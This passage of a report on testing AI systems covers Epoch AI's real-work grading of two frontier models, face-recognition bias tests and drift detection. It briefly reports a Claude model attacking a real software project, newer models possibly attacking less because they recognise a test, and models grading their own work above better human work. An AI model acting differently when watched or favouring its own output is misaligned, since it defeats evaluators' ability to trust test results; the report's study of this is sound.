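General-purpose AI models are harder still to test under realistic conditions, because people use them for almost anything. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task.

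A buyer who relied on the index would have expected no difference. The tasks came from one organisation, whose own staff graded the results, so another employer might find a smaller gap or one in the other direction. Employers therefore have reason to test a model on the work it will do rather than rely on the index. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an employer can't safely let them do the grading.

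Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may have attacked less because they recognised the test, and a tester cannot tell which from those runs alone. Houston's firearms laboratory had a similar problem when its examiners answered differently on the mock cases they spotted, because it could not be sure why.

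### Stating a domain and testing locally

PCAST's rule suggests that a certificate should state the conditions in which the test results apply. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues for something similar under the EU AI Act, which requires "robustness" without defining it. The paper recommends that developers specify which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes. For software that reads CT scans, those might include changes in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. It also recommends that standards for particular uses list such changes, because the general standards now planned are not that detailed.

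For face recognition, a certificate could specify the image sharpness, database size and operating threshold. Software can enforce some of this, for example by refusing blurred pictures. Without enforcement, a stated domain depends on users reading it, and the British inspectors' findings give little reason to rely on that. Stating a domain also works badly for a chatbot, because a domain broad enough to cover what people ask would be impossible to test, and users would ignore a narrow one.

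A hospital can instead run the system on its own patients, without acting on its answers, and compare those answers with what happened to the patients. This catches all three kinds of shift, but it takes a lot of patients. Telling a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90% requires 183 positive cases. At the Michigan hospital's rate of sepsis, finding that many would take about 2,800 stays, or less than a month of admissions. For a cancer found in one patient in a thousand, it would take 183,000 patients, which no clinic could manage alone.

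### Minimums for each group

A regulator could also require the system to meet the same minimum in every group, which is possible even where base rates differ, but choosing the groups is difficult. Suppose the limit on false positives were 6%, applied separately by sex and by ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.80, the police software would pass, with rates of 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, even though the rate for Black women was 9.9%. The overall rate for Black people was lower because it included Black men, whose rate was only 0.4%.

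Checking error rates for each group separately requires a larger test. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of people in each of six groups trigger a false match requires roughly 1,800 people, or 300 per group, with no false matches among them. The National Physical Laboratory tested between 45 and 86 people per group. It found no false matches among 60 Black women volunteers at a threshold of 0.90, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

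The Home Office has said the new software shows "no statistically significant bias", a phrase that needs care because a small test can miss a real difference. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At the 0.85 setting, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white women had none, but the test was too small for this difference to be significant. With fewer volunteers, the much larger gap at 0.80 might not have been significant either. Under this rule, a developer has the best chance of passing by testing as few people as possible. It would be safer to require the upper confidence limit for each group's error rate to fall below the permitted maximum, so that a small test makes passing harder.

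### Why drift is hard to detect

All of these checks describe a system at one moment. American and European monitoring rules rely on someone noticing if performance later declines, which researchers call drift. The simplest way to detect drift is to compare new inputs, such as the brightness of images or the ages of patients, with those in the test. This works immediately because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers for the new cases. But it will flag harmless changes and miss changes in the correct answer for the same inputs.

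Another alarm watches how often the system reports a positive:

share positive = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

A system with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate reports a positive for 13.5% of people when the base rate is 10%. That share falls to 11.5% if sensitivity drops to 70%, but also if the system's accuracy stays the same and the base rate drops to 7.6%. An alarm based only on the share of positives would therefore respond the same way whether the system had started missing more patients or the population had become healthier.

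Checking whether test results hold in use requires knowing the correct answers for real cases, and these may take years to arrive. FBI examiners had been declaring hairs indistinguishable under the microscope long before DNA analysis could check their conclusions. In a 2002 study that PCAST cites, DNA analysis showed that 11% of the hairs they had matched in real cases came from different people. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

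Users often learn whether a system was right only when it gives a positive result. Police investigate the faces that a search returns, so they may learn that one was wrong, but nobody looks for the people it failed to return. Even wrong matches can go unrecorded. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

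Clinics can detect a fall in sensitivity by checking a random sample of cases, including those the system reported as negative. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 people who have the condition. If 1% of patients have it, someone has to establish whether the condition is present in about 7,000 patients. A clinic that checked 50 a week would need more than two and a half years. Fifty clinics checking at that rate could pool their results and finish in about three weeks, provided they all used the same version at the same operating threshold and the decline affected them all.
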